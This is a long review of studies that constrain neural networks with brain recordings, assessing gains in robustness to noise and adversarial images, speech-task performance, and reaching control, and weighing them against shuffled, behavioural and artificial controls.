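A probe tests whether a simple readout can recover some information from a layer. If the probe's score improves, the network may have acquired that information, or it may only represent the same information more strongly. Ridge probes favour strong directions, so amplifying the weak colour unit in the disc example would improve a colour probe's score without adding any information about colour. Similarly, brain-tuning may have added information about words to BrainWavLM, or it may have amplified a signal that the network had already learned from ordinary speech.

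A probe can show that a layer contains certain information, but not whether later layers use it. For example, a layer can carry the speaker's identity because voices differ, even if the network's output never depends on it. Intrinsic dimension reveals even less about content. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it estimates how many degrees of freedom a representation has but does not identify them. Two layers could have the same dimension even if one described accents and the other described plots.

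Showing how a network computes something requires changing its internal activity and observing the effect. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) describes a text-only language network that could predict activity in auditory cortex. Her group suspected that the predictions relied on word length, because words with more letters tend to have more sounds. After they located and disrupted the network's information about word length, it could no longer predict auditory cortex activity.

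A similar experiment on a brain-tuned speech network could disrupt the directions that the semantic probe uses. If this removed the gain in predicting activity in language regions, but disrupting other equally strong directions did not, that would be good evidence that brain-tuning works by strengthening information about words.

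## Do brain-constrained networks generalise better or resist disturbance?

Most studies that train networks on brain data report some improvement in performance. In vision, the usual gain is greater tolerance of noise and of image changes designed to mislead the network. In speech, it is better performance on tasks involving words and sentences. Many of the gains are modest, and some come with a small loss elsewhere.

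Better performance does not show which preference the brain data added. A brain-constrained network might name noisy photographs more accurately because it relies more on an object's shape and less on its texture, but its accuracy could also rise for other reasons. A direct test would use images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Only some of the studies include this kind of test.

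### Two ways to disturb an image

Corruptions such as random noise, blur or fog are the same for every network. An adversarial attack is tailored to one network. For a photograph x with the label y, the attacker looks for the change τ that does the most damage without altering any pixel by more than a small amount ε:

maximise loss(x + τ, y), with |τᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The gradient shows the attacker which way to change each pixel. The fast gradient sign method changes them all in one step. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and usually finds a more damaging change.

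Such small changes can matter because their effects add up. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of 1,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and every weight either 0.1 or −0.1. If the attacker changes each pixel by 0.003 in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by 1,000 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.3. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the output typically moves by only about 0.01. A network can therefore withstand heavy noise and still fail under an attack too faint for a person to see.

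The standard defence is adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the network to label the altered images correctly. It is a baseline for judging the gains from brain data.

### Early results from mouse and monkey visual cortex

Three studies trained image classifiers with recordings from primary visual cortex (V1). Each compared the result with the same network trained without brain data, and with a control that received brain data matched to the wrong images:

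| Test | No brain data | Brain data | Mismatched brain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: accuracy with the most noise | about 20% | about 50% | in between |
| Li and colleagues: median change needed to fool the network | 0.0025 | 0.0034 | 0.0030 |
| Safarani and colleagues: relative accuracy on distorted images | 100% | 118% | 98% |
| Safarani and colleagues: accuracy on clean images | 49.3% | 46.3% | 44.7% |
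| Pirlot and colleagues: accuracy on clean images, small network | 47.4% | 52.3% | within 0.4 points of brain data |

Li and colleagues used greyscale photographs in ten categories, so guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The mouse data made the network much better at naming noisy photographs and slightly worse at naming clean ones. The more weight they gave the brain loss, the more noise the network tolerated. A larger network showed the same pattern on 100 categories. These tests show that the network tolerated random changes better, but not which image features it came to rely on. Li and colleagues also mention early signs of better learning from few examples and better transfer to new kinds of image, but give no figures.

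Safarani and colleagues tested the networks on small photographs from 200 categories, distorted in 14 ways at five strengths each. For each distortion, they divided the brain-constrained network's accuracy by the ordinary network's, then averaged these ratios to get a score. If the ordinary network names 20 percent of distorted photographs correctly, a score of 118 percent corresponds to about 24 percent for the brain-constrained network.

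The network improved on nine of the 14 distortions, mainly noise, blur and digital degradation such as pixelation. It did no better than the ordinary network on weather effects such as snow and fog, and it lost three points of accuracy on clean photographs.

This network never saw a distorted photograph in training, so it's not obvious how the brain data could have prepared it for them. Another experiment by Safarani and colleagues suggests that a network can become robust by learning to match a robust system's responses to clean images. They trained the early layers of one network directly on distorted photographs and fitted a readout that predicted V1 responses from those layers. They then trained a fresh network to match the predicted responses to clean photographs only. In most cases, the fresh network was nearly as robust as the one that had seen the distortions.

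They also varied the balance between classifying images and predicting V1. Networks that predicted V1 better were more robust, even after allowing for their accuracy on clean photographs. This relation almost disappeared when the responses were mismatched.

Improvements on clean images are less common. Pirlot and colleagues used recordings from monkeys to raise the accuracy of a small network with four convolutional layers by almost five percentage points on 100 categories. An earlier method by Federer and colleagues had reached 49.5 percent.

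The mistakes also became slightly more sensible. The 100 categories form 20 broader groups, so calling an apple a pear is a closer guess than calling it a bus. The reported accuracies imply that the share of mistakes that fell within the correct group rose from 22 to 26 percent. This may reflect a preference for grouping images by meaning, but a more accurate network might make closer guesses even without such a preference.

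The gain was much smaller in a stronger network, ResNet-50, which improved from 68.1 to 68.6 percent. With larger weights on the brain loss, it did worse than with ordinary training. The half-point gain is weak evidence because Pirlot and colleagues trained only three networks at each setting.

They tested robustness with the fast gradient sign method. The small brain-constrained network did better than the ordinary one under weak and moderate attacks, but not under strong ones, when none of the networks could recognise the images. Matched brain data gave more protection than mismatched data, although accuracy on clean images was almost the same with both.

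### Measuring the preference for content over noise

Safarani and colleagues also examined what their network had become sensitive to. They took a noisy photograph x₀, recorded the activity f(x₀) in the layer constrained by V1 data, and searched for a new image x that would evoke similar activity using a limited amount of contrast:

minimise ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖², with ‖x‖² ≤ r²

When the contrast limit r is too small to rebuild the whole photograph, the search puts the contrast where it affects the layer most. If the layer's sensitivity along some direction in the image is λ, the rebuilt image keeps roughly λ/(λ + γ) of the original along that direction, where γ grows as the limit tightens. The rebuilt image therefore mainly shows the content to which the layer is most sensitive.

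Images rebuilt from the ordinary network kept much of the background noise, while those from the brain-constrained network had less noise and stronger edges, often around the main object. In a further test on 70 clean photographs, the brain-constrained network also placed more of the limited contrast in regions where people are likely to look. It did so even compared with the network trained on distorted photographs, so the two may be robust for different reasons.

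A general shift from fine to coarse detail could also reduce noise, so Safarani and colleagues adjusted the original noisy photographs to have the same mix of fine and coarse detail as the rebuilt ones. Such a shift could not explain the whole difference, because the adjusted photographs had more background noise and weaker edges than the rebuilt ones. This is fairly direct evidence that brain data changed what the network responds to. It doesn't prove that the change made the network robust, and Safarani and colleagues call the link purely correlational.

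### How the gains compare with adversarial training

Of the three early studies, only the one by Li and colleagues gives figures that allow a comparison with adversarial training. They took 1,000 photographs and searched for the smallest change to each that made the network answer wrongly. The median size of this change rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an increase of 36 percent. Both values are smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary 256-level digital image.

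Li and colleagues report a figure of 0.029, or about seven steps, for adversarial training. The brain data therefore closed only about 3 percent of the gap between ordinary and adversarial training. It was far too weak a defence against attacks to replace adversarial training.

The comparison favours adversarial training in one respect, because that method optimises resistance to exactly this kind of attack. It takes a lot of computation, and Li and colleagues report that it protects much less well when the attacker limits the change differently, such as by the number of pixels altered. Their own network was never trained against any attack, yet its resistance improved under three of the four measures of the size of the change they tried. They suggest combining the two methods.

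A network that perfectly matched individual sites in the brain might not be much more robust than an adversarially trained network. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) measured how sensitive individual sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques were to small, deliberately chosen changes in an image. As its title suggests, adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as these sites. People's resistance to such changes would then have to come partly from how the brain combines many neurons, which matching single sites might not capture.

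Robustness also doesn't require a closer match to the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared networks with macaque V4 and IT by how closely decisions decoded from their activity agreed on each image. Nine adversarially trained networks agreed with the monkeys no better than other networks did, and they agreed less with ordinary networks.

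This seems to conflict with Kong and colleagues' finding that robust networks predict macaque V1 better. The two studies used different brain areas and measures, and adversarial training could plausibly improve a network's match with early visual processing but not with later decisions about objects.

### Later visual areas give more robust networks

Li and colleagues had expected areas beyond V1 to help more. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with human fMRI in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*. They chose seven visual areas, from V1 to TO, where the temporal and occipital lobes meet. For each area, they fitted a predictor to one person's responses to about 8,900 photographs, then used its predictions to constrain a ResNet-18 as it learned to sort images into 50 categories.

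All seven networks kept more of their accuracy than the controls when attacked with projected gradient descent. Brain data from V1 and V2 helped least, V4 helped more, three later areas helped more still, and TO helped most. The same order appeared with four other attacks and, more weakly, with a different set of small images. The order was similar with data from three other people.

The advantage also carried over to another task. Shao and colleagues froze the networks and trained new decoders to write captions from their activity. When they attacked these captioning systems, the ones built on networks aligned with later brain areas were again more robust. The robustness was therefore in the networks' representations, not just in the final classifier.

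However, the ranking of the areas may partly reflect the quality of the recordings. TO had a higher noise ceiling than the other areas, and its predictor was the most accurate. TO is also sensitive to motion, so it is surprising that it helped most with recognising still photographs. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether TO helped because of what it represents or because its signal was cleaner. Adding noise to the TO data until it was as unreliable as the V1 data would help to separate these explanations.

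They also divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean photographs. This makes it easier to compare how quickly the networks fail, but hides any loss of accuracy on the clean photographs.

Shao and colleagues directly measured whether networks rely more on shape or texture. They used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and recorded which object the network named. The control networks mostly chose the object that matched the texture. Networks constrained by later brain areas more often chose the one that matched the shape, which people nearly always choose.

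Five other networks were trained with different amounts of weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, to test whether any smoothing method would have the same effect. Weight decay made the networks' outputs change more gradually as the image changed, but it produced less of a shape preference than constraining networks with data from later brain areas did. The brain-constrained networks also resisted attacks designed for an ordinary network better than weight-decay networks of similar smoothness did. Brain data therefore seems to do more than smooth the output, though weight decay is a much weaker baseline than adversarial training.

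### Does a preference for coarse detail explain the robustness?

Faint noise added to a photograph barely changes its coarse outlines, so a network that relies on them might be harder to fool. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on the networks from the earlier study.

They measured detail in cycles per image, the number of light and dark stripe pairs that would fit across it. An attack with a limited budget should concentrate on the detail that most affects the network. They therefore analysed successful attacks to find out which levels of detail each network relied on, then related this reliance to robustness:

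| Level of detail (cycles per image) | Correlation between reliance and robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The more robust networks relied more on very coarse detail and less on the finest band in the table. Robustness correlated most strongly, at 0.98, with reliance on detail from 28 to 56 cycles, a narrow band that other research had found to be critical for human object recognition. That correlation makes reliance on this band look like the explanation for the networks' robustness.

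Shao and colleagues then tried to produce the preference without brain data. In 30 or 50 percent of the training images, they scrambled the structure outside a chosen band, so that only detail within the band was useful. Networks trained to favour the 28-to-56 band did not become more robust, and some became less so. Networks trained to favour coarse detail became slightly more robust, even though their reliance on it had shifted much further than in the brain-constrained networks. Neither method made the networks' geometry much more like the brain's.

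The change in detail is therefore probably a side effect of learning a more brain-like representation, and accounts for at most a small part of the robustness. The shape preference also rises with robustness from area to area and may be another side effect, so it needs the same kind of test.

### Agreement with people and new visual categories

Kapitonova and Ball found that their motor-control networks performed better with noisy sensors after training with brain data. They also summarise three more vision studies. In one, Dapello and colleagues (2023) aligned networks with recordings from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which made the networks more robust to adversarial attacks and brought their behaviour closer to that of humans.

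Agreement with people is a more specific test than accuracy. Two networks can each name 80 percent of photographs correctly but fail on different ones, and only one may fail on the photographs that people also find hard. The result therefore suggests that IT data adds a preference for human-like decisions. The behavioural comparison measures that preference but doesn't identify the features behind the decisions. The summary gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell from it whether IT data closed more of the gap to adversarial training than the mouse data did.

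Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision network called ReAlnet to predict human EEG, which improved its match with both brain activity and behaviour. As in the IT study, the network became more like people, which matters for a model of human vision but need not make it better at recognising objects. The improvement also suggests that recordings from outside the skull carry enough information to change a network usefully, despite their poor spatial detail.

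Chen and colleagues (2026) aligned the structure of a network's image representations with the structure of fMRI responses, and the network generalised better to visual categories. This study comes closest to testing the claim that the brain's geometry makes new categories easier to learn. According to the theory of few-shot learning, this could happen in several ways, including through greater distance between categories or less overlap within them. The accuracy gain alone doesn't show which of these the fMRI data produced.

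### Speech networks and the preference for meaning

In speech networks, brain-tuning seems to add a preference for meaning over sound. Moussa and colleagues tested this on Wav2Vec2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper, each with about 90 million weights. The fMRI data came from eight people who each heard 6.4 hours of stories, less than 0.7 percent of the 960 hours of audio originally used to train Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT.

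They compared the networks before and after brain-tuning on six tasks, none of which used the stories:

- Transcribing speech (Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT only)
- Choosing which of 46 actions a spoken request calls for
- Classifying a sentence by type
- Detecting which speech sounds occur in a clip
- Recognising a single command word
- Recognising the speaker's emotion

Brain-tuning improved performance on the first five tasks in every network tested. Emotion recognition improved slightly in one network and worsened slightly in the other two. The lack of a consistent gain fits the idea that brain-tuning biases networks towards meaning, because listeners can often judge emotion from tone of voice without following the words.

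The tasks are an imperfect test of meaning, however. The two with the largest gains, on speech sounds and sentence types, don't test it directly, and even choosing the right action may not require much understanding. Moussa and colleagues cite earlier work in which speech networks relied on the sounds of words to classify what a speaker wanted. For instance, a network could learn that requests containing the sound of "alarm" usually call for the alarm clock.

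The scoring also makes the gains harder to interpret. For every task except transcription, Moussa and colleagues trained a probe on each layer and averaged the results. If a network's best layer scores 0.8 before and after brain-tuning, while its late layers improve from 0.5 to 0.7, the average rises but someone who uses the best layer gains nothing. This is plausible because brain-tuning mainly adds linguistic information to the late layers. The objection applies less to transcription, for which they trained the whole network.

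Comparing similar-sounding words with words related in meaning gives better evidence of a shift towards meaning than the task scores do, because it directly measures how strongly the models' representations reflect meaning rather than sound. Across 2,000 words, the shift appeared in the late layers of Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT.

Most of the alternatives that Moussa and colleagues tried worked less well. Further training on the same audio without fMRI changed little, and training on fMRI from the wrong parts of the stories generally made the networks worse. Using a larger speech network as the teacher helped, but generally less than using the brain data. The exception was Llama 2, a text network, which improved Wav2Vec2.0's detection of speech sounds and sentence types slightly more than the brain data did.

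Whisper's results make it less clear that the networks improved because they came to match the brain better. Brain-tuning raised the match with language regions by about 30 percent in Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly in Whisper's encoder, whose task performance still improved substantially. On some tasks, the encoder had initially done about as well as always guessing the most common answer, which left it more room to improve. Sound properties also accounted for less of its match with language regions after brain-tuning, so the match may have come to depend on different information even though its size didn't change significantly.

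Brain-tuning removed little acoustic information from the networks. The brain-tuned HuBERT performed nearly as well as a version of HuBERT with more than three times as many weights, although Moussa and colleagues found that brain-tuning helped larger networks less.

Kapitonova and Ball report that the benefits again extended to semantic tasks when Moussa and Toneva trained a speech network on data from several listeners at once. Pooling listeners should favour features that many people share over features specific to one person. Better task scores are consistent with this, but testing it would require comparing pooled data with the same amount of data from one listener.

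### Text, other sounds and reasoning

In an early attempt with a text network, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to predict fMRI and MEG recordings from people reading a chapter of a book. This biased BERT towards features that predict brain activity, but Kapitonova and Ball report that its performance on language tasks stayed about the same.

One possible reason for the difference from speech is that BERT, like other text networks, already represented word meanings well, so it had much less to gain from a signal that emphasises meaning. A speech network has to work out the words from sound, so this kind of signal can add information that the network lacks.

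Kapitonova and Ball also list some more recent studies with positive results:

- Negi and colleagues (2025) used fMRI from bilingual people, and their networks improved on language tasks in several languages. The recordings may favour meanings that the languages share over features of one language.
- Freteault and colleagues (2025) tuned auditory networks on fMRI and improved several tasks that involve sound. The most likely added preference is for sound features that the brain distinguishes.
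- Xiao and colleagues (2026) used fMRI to guide the fine-tuning of a network's weights and improved its performance on tests of deductive reasoning. It is unclear which preference the brain data would have added.

All three studies report gains in task performance, which doesn't test the suggested preferences. For the bilingual study, a direct test could check whether translations of the same sentence moved closer together than unrelated sentences in one language. A test for the auditory study would need sounds that differ in ways people notice and in ways they don't.

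The reasoning result is the hardest to explain. A brain scan shows which parts of the brain are active during a problem, but it averages over many neurons and several seconds, while a deduction can depend on a single word such as "not" or "unless". The scans might still help identify which weights are worth changing, even if they don't supply the steps of the reasoning. A comparison with scans from the wrong problems would show whether the network needed the information in the matching scans or whether any similar choice of weights would have worked as well.

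## Do the gains come from the brain data itself?

A network may perform better after training on brain recordings because it learned something from the brain, or because the extra term in the loss kept it from fitting its training examples too closely. Almost any added term can have this effect, which alone sometimes improves performance on new examples. The recordings may also contain information that researchers could get more easily from other sources.

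Control experiments replace the recordings with data that share only some of their properties. Shuffled recordings, for example, keep the responses but pair them with the wrong stimuli. If the network gains just as much from them, the gain didn't depend on the correct pairing. If it gains less, the difference came from information about the stimuli, though that information might not have to come from a brain.

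### Surrogate data in an early vision study

*Improved object recognition using neural networks* (Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2019) trained a small image classifier on 100 categories while matching one early layer to V1 recordings from three anaesthetised monkeys shown 270 photographs. The brain loss compared the similarities between photographs in that layer with those in V1, and applied only during the first 10 of 100 passes through the training data. Accuracy rose from 46.5 to 49.7 percent.

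They then replaced the recordings with three kinds of surrogate data:

- Shuffled V1 data, in which they reassigned each neuron's responses to random photographs, separately for each neuron. This keeps every neuron's range of firing rates but removes any information about which photographs look alike to V1.
- Random numbers with the same mean and variance as the V1 data.
- Random numbers with the same variance but a mean about ten times as high.

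The shuffled data worked nearly as well as the real data. Random numbers with the right mean worked less well, but still better than no brain loss. The share of mistakes that fell within the correct broader group followed a similar pattern. It was 22.8 percent without a brain loss, 23.9 percent with either real or shuffled data, 23.7 percent with random numbers with the right mean, and 22.6 percent with random numbers with the wrong mean.

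The mean may matter because it affects how similar the layer is trained to make its responses to different photographs. If the target responses to two photographs are independent random numbers with mean μ and variance σ², their cosine similarity is about μ²/(μ² + σ²). With the V1 values, a mean of 0.495 and a standard deviation of 0.582, this is 0.42. With a mean of 5, it is 0.99. Training with the matched random numbers therefore pushes the layer to keep its responses to all the photographs moderately different, while training with the numbers that have a mean of 5 pushes it to make them nearly identical. Federer and colleagues also found that the layer's activity varied more after training with V1 data. Much of the benefit may have come from making the responses to different photographs less similar, which requires a sensible target similarity but no recordings.

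A better training method also removed most of the gain. With Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, the network reached 49.2 percent without brain data and 50.1 percent with it.

### Motor cortex against six controls

Kapitonova and Ball ran more demanding control experiments when they used CCA to align two neural networks that moved a simulated arm with activity in the motor cortex of three macaques. One was a GRU, a recurrent network that carries an internal state from one moment to the next. It received new feedback every 10 milliseconds. The other was a Transformer, which saw only the starting position and the target and produced all 40 sets of muscle commands at once.

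Each controller had 400 milliseconds to reach a target 10 centimetres away. Kapitonova and Ball compared the cortical data with six alternatives:

| Control | What the controller matched instead | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Nothing | Whether the extra loss helps at all |
| Recorded movement | The monkey's hand position and velocity at five time offsets | Whether movement data would be enough |
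| Ring | Signals that grow in the direction of the target, plus smooth random ones | Whether a simple code for direction would be enough |
| Gaussian | Smooth random signals with the cortical eigenspectrum | Whether the spread of variance would be enough |
| Synthetic spikes | Random spike trains with realistic firing rates | Whether spike-like statistics would be enough |
| Shuffled | Real cortical activity from the wrong reaches | Whether the pairing matters |

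They ran every setting 100 times from different random starts and took the median squared error at the end of the reach. On the 28 targets used in training, the cortical data lowered this error by 12.9 to 72.5 percent compared with training on the task alone, across the six combinations of monkey and controller. For the GRU and the second monkey, the error fell from 60.7 to 26.8 square millimetres, which is about 7.8 to 5.2 millimetres along each axis.

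They also tested eight targets left out of the controller's training, and eight new directions used neither in that training nor in preparing the cortical data. Training with the cortical data again outperformed training on the task alone in all six combinations. But some new directions were only one degree from an old one, so this is a mild test of generalisation.

### Recorded movement comes close

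Across the three sets of targets there were 18 comparisons. Cortical data gave the lowest median error in 10 of them and recorded movement in the other 8. The split by monkey is more informative:

| Monkey | Cortical data best | Recorded movement best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without the second monkey, recorded movement would lead by 8 to 4.

Kapitonova and Ball also ran a stricter analysis, choosing the strength of the alignment on half of the runs and measuring the error on the other half. Averaged over the six combinations, the cortical data gave 26.9 percent less error than the movement data on the trained targets and 16.7 percent less on the new directions. On the targets left out of training, the difference was not significant. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the estimates differ. On trained targets, the split analysis implies that the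 cortical data cut the error by about 42 percent and the movement data by 21 percent, while the medians from all 100 runs give reductions of about 49 and 41 percent.

Kapitonova and Ball deserve credit for the strength of the movement control, which they chose as the best of several candidates in preliminary tests. Its strength also matters in practice, because a camera can record hand movements without surgery. The cortical and movement data also overlap. Kapitonova and Ball kept only the four-dimensional part of the cortical activity that best predicted hand position and velocity, so some of what the controllers learned from the cortical data may have been the movement itself.

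For the second and third monkeys, the cortical data ran from 200 milliseconds before the movement began to 200 milliseconds after, whereas the movement data covered the reach itself. The cortical data could therefore include preparation for the movement. This might be an advantage of recording from the brain, but the two datasets then differ in timing as well as source.

The statistical tests use the training runs as the sample, not the monkeys, so they show that the result is reliable for these three sets of recordings but not that data from a fourth monkey would help. Both authors are affiliated with the University of Freiburg and a company, NeuroMentum AI, so replication by an independent group would add some confidence.

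### What shuffling the reaches shows

Correctly paired cortical data gave much better results than shuffled data, with 44 to 51 percent less error in the split analysis, depending on the set of targets. The controller therefore needs cortical activity that belongs to the right reach, not just realistic activity.

A comparison with shuffled data alone could exaggerate the value of the recordings, because the wrong pairing may do harm. It pushes the controller to treat a reach to the left like some other reach, which conflicts with the task. On trained targets, shuffled data gave less error than the task-only control in three of the six combinations and more in the other three, so it had no consistent effect. The GRU controllers also did best when the shuffled data had little influence, at a strength of 0.1 or 0.2 on a scale that went up to 4, compared with 1.0 to 2.2 for correctly paired data.

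### Noise and trajectory tangling

Kapitonova and Ball then added noise to all the feedback that the GRUs received, without retraining them. The position noise had a standard deviation of 2.5 to 10 centimetres, which is severe for a 10-centimetre reach. Averaged over the noise levels, the error was 26 to 31 millimetres with cortical data and 41 to 42 millimetres with the task alone. Cortical data also gave lower errors than the ring, Gaussian, synthetic and shuffled controls in every monkey. Compared with recorded movement, cortical data gave lower errors only in the second monkey, with no significant difference in the other two.

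One possible reason for the robustness is low trajectory tangling, a known feature of motor cortex. As a controller carries out a reach, its internal state traces a path through activity space. The path is tangled if two nearly identical states are heading in different directions, because a small disturbance could then push the controller onto the wrong course. For a state xᵢ that is changing at a rate vᵢ, tangling is

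Qᵢ = max over j of ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / (‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + 0.1s²)

where j runs over the states at other moments and in other reaches, and s² is the total variance of the states. The term 0.1s² keeps the result finite when two states coincide. Suppose s² is 1 and two states have rates of change whose squared difference is 1. If the squared distance between the states is 0.01, the ratio is 9.1. If it is 1, the ratio is only 0.9.

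Training with cortical data lowered median tangling by 48 to 68 percent compared with training on the task alone, although the loss did not penalize tangling. Across the 21 combinations of monkey and training method, lower tangling correlated with lower reaching error (ρ = 0.69). Kapitonova and Ball suggest that the controllers acquired low tangling from the cortex and that it helped them.

The controls weaken this explanation. All five artificial or altered sources, including the random signals, also reduced tangling. In the third monkey, recorded movement reduced it more than cortical data did. Low tangling may therefore come partly from matching any smooth signal. Training networks on the task alone, with a penalty on Q added to the loss, would test whether low tangling is enough to produce the gains.

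### Building in a known feature of the brain

Some networks use general facts about the brain instead of recorded responses to particular stimuli. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) replaced the first stage of image classifiers with a fixed model of V1. The model has filters that respond to stripes of various angles and widths, imitations of simple and complex cells, and random noise like that of real neurons. On a combined test of adversarial attacks and ordinary image corruptions, the resulting networks, called VOneNets, beat the original ones by 18 percent and the best existing defences by 3 percent.

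In their published reports (NeurIPS, 2020), the reviewers questioned how much of this was due to V1. One noted that the networks had improved only marginally on ordinary corruptions and that the noise seemed to be the main source of robustness. Another pointed out that noise and large filters might help without being specific to V1. However, about 70 percent of the protection against attacks remains when the noise is switched off during the attack, so the noise doesn't only confuse the attacker.

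Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) later added the stages of vision before the cortex and reported further benefits in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead argues for wavelets, a standard mathematical way of splitting an image into patterns of different sizes. If wavelets work better, the benefit probably comes from a sensible set of fixed filters rather than from closely imitating a monkey's brain.

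*TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2024) uses an even simpler fact, that neighbouring cells in the brain tend to have similar functions. It arranges each layer's units on an imaginary sheet. The loss rewards similarity between the sheet of weights and a blurred copy of it, so neighbouring units develop similar weights.

This lowered the effective dimension of both vision and language networks, and the reduction depended on how smooth the sheet was rather than on how well the network performed. The networks also lost less performance when small weights were removed. In one language network, shrinking the smoothed layers by 80 percent cut the total number of weights from 125.6 million to 102.3 million with little loss of performance, especially when the sheet was very smooth.

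But the constraint made image recognition worse, reducing accuracy by 25 percent at the strongest setting. TopoNets matched brain recordings better than TDANN, an earlier network with a similar layout, but this comparison doesn't show that adding the layout to an ordinary network improves its match. The main benefit of TopoNets is that they are easier to compress, and this doesn't require any recordings. The spectral-steering experiment also raised reverse predictivity with a penalty that used no recordings.

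### Starting from mouse neurons

The MICrONS data combine activity, positions and wiring for neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) used these data to set up small recurrent networks with one unit for each of 312 neurons. The positions set a penalty on long connections, and the wiring set a target for how easily signals can spread through the network.

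The starting weights, however, came from recorded activity. Shakiba and colleagues multiplied random positive numbers by two measures of how closely each pair of neurons had fired together while the mouse watched videos. They then trained the networks to choose a direction towards a remembered goal, to decide which of two noisy signals was stronger, and to respond or hold back depending on an earlier signal (Go/NoGo). Average accuracy over 20 runs was:

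| Starting weights | Positions | Goal | Noisy signals | Go/NoGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 62.5% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Ordinary | Real | 75.8% | about 50% | about 50% |
| From activity | Artificial grid | 96.3% | 86.2% | 92.7% |
| From activity | Real | 98.5% | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| From activity, permuted | Real | 96.3% | 84.7% | 95.1% |
| From activity, resampled | Real | 72.2% | 53.2% | about 50% |

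All the networks except the first also used the wiring target. The activity-based weights made by far the largest difference in this comparison, and adding real positions helped little. But with ordinary starting weights and a different wiring penalty, real positions raised accuracy from about 50 percent to 81 percent on the noisy signals and to 94 percent on Go/NoGo.

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Permuting the weights did no harm, which suggests that only their distribution matters, yet drawing new weights from the same distribution removed most of the gain. In a matrix with almost 100,000 entries, shuffling the weights individually should have nearly the same effect as drawing new ones. The permutation may instead have reassigned whole neurons to new positions, which would preserve the pattern of weights between them. In that case, the control shows only that the weights needn't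 match the positions, and the pattern could still matter.

The ordinary networks are also a weak baseline. Go/NoGo has only two possible signals, and a network that stays at chance on it probably has an unsuitable setup. The ordinary starting weights were both positive and negative, while the activity-based ones were all positive and on a different scale. A fairer comparison would start from the same random positive numbers, scaled the same way, but leave out the mouse's activity.

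### Human judgements as the teacher

Human judgements can also supply the target for a network's geometry, without brain scans. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), a study led by Lukas Muttenthaler that *Nature* published in November 2025, used judgements about which of three images is the odd one out. The researchers trained a teacher network to imitate human similarity judgements, then trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's similarities, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*.

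The human data raised the teacher's agreement with people from 50 to 68 percent on coarse distinctions, but only from 57 to 59 percent on fine ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the aligned networks were also more robust and generalised better.

Learning from a teacher can change a network even if the teacher wasn't trained on human judgements. To control for this, the researchers also trained networks to copy the original teacher, before it was aligned with human judgements. Agreement with people improved less in these networks than in those that copied the human-aligned teacher, and in some it fell. Much of the gain in agreement therefore came from the human judgements themselves.

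Human visual judgements, much like recorded movements in motor control, are behavioural data that are cheaper to collect than brain recordings and reflect some of the same processing. Training the same network on the same photographs, once with judgements and once with brain recordings, would show whether the recordings add anything beyond the judgements.

### Which gains need the correct pairing?

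Together with the controls from earlier vision and speech studies, these results show that the answer depends on the gain:

| Gain | Result with the wrong pairing |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images (Federer and colleagues; Pirlot and colleagues) | Nearly the whole gain remains |
| Resistance to adversarial changes (Li and colleagues) | About half of the gain remains |
| Accuracy on distorted images (Safarani and colleagues) | No gain |
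| Speech tasks (Moussa and colleagues) | Generally worse than before training |
| Reaching accuracy (Kapitonova and Ball) | No consistent gain |
| Less tangling (Kapitonova and Ball) | A smaller reduction remains |

Responses with suitable statistics seem to be almost enough to improve accuracy on clean images. The gains on distorted images, speech and reaching require responses paired with the right stimulus or movement, but that information can sometimes come from sources other than a brain. Recorded movement provided much of the benefit for reaching, and training a speech network with a LLaMA teacher made word meanings about as easy to decode from it as training with fMRI did. The similarities between images that Li and colleagues derived from mouse cortex also closely resemble the similarities between the images' pixels.

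The gains in deductive reasoning, multilingual tasks and new visual categories still have to be tested with both kinds of control. Training on shuffled scans would show whether it matters that each scan is paired with the right stimulus, and training with a behavioural or artificial teacher would show whether the information has to come from a brain. For the MICrONS networks, the most useful next step is to compare them with networks that start from random positive weights.

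## When does a high brain-alignment score mislead?

A network can predict brain activity well without computing anything the way the brain does. A misleading score can result from how researchers split the recordings, from the measure they use, or from stimuli so easy that good and bad models score alike.

### Neighbouring moments in training and test data

Brain activity drifts slowly, so two responses recorded a few seconds apart tend to be similar whatever the person is reading. A shuffled split assigns single sentences at random to the training or test data, so sentences from one passage end up in both. A regression can then predict a test response partly from a training response recorded close to it in time. Most researchers avoid this by using a contiguous split, which holds out whole passages or stories.

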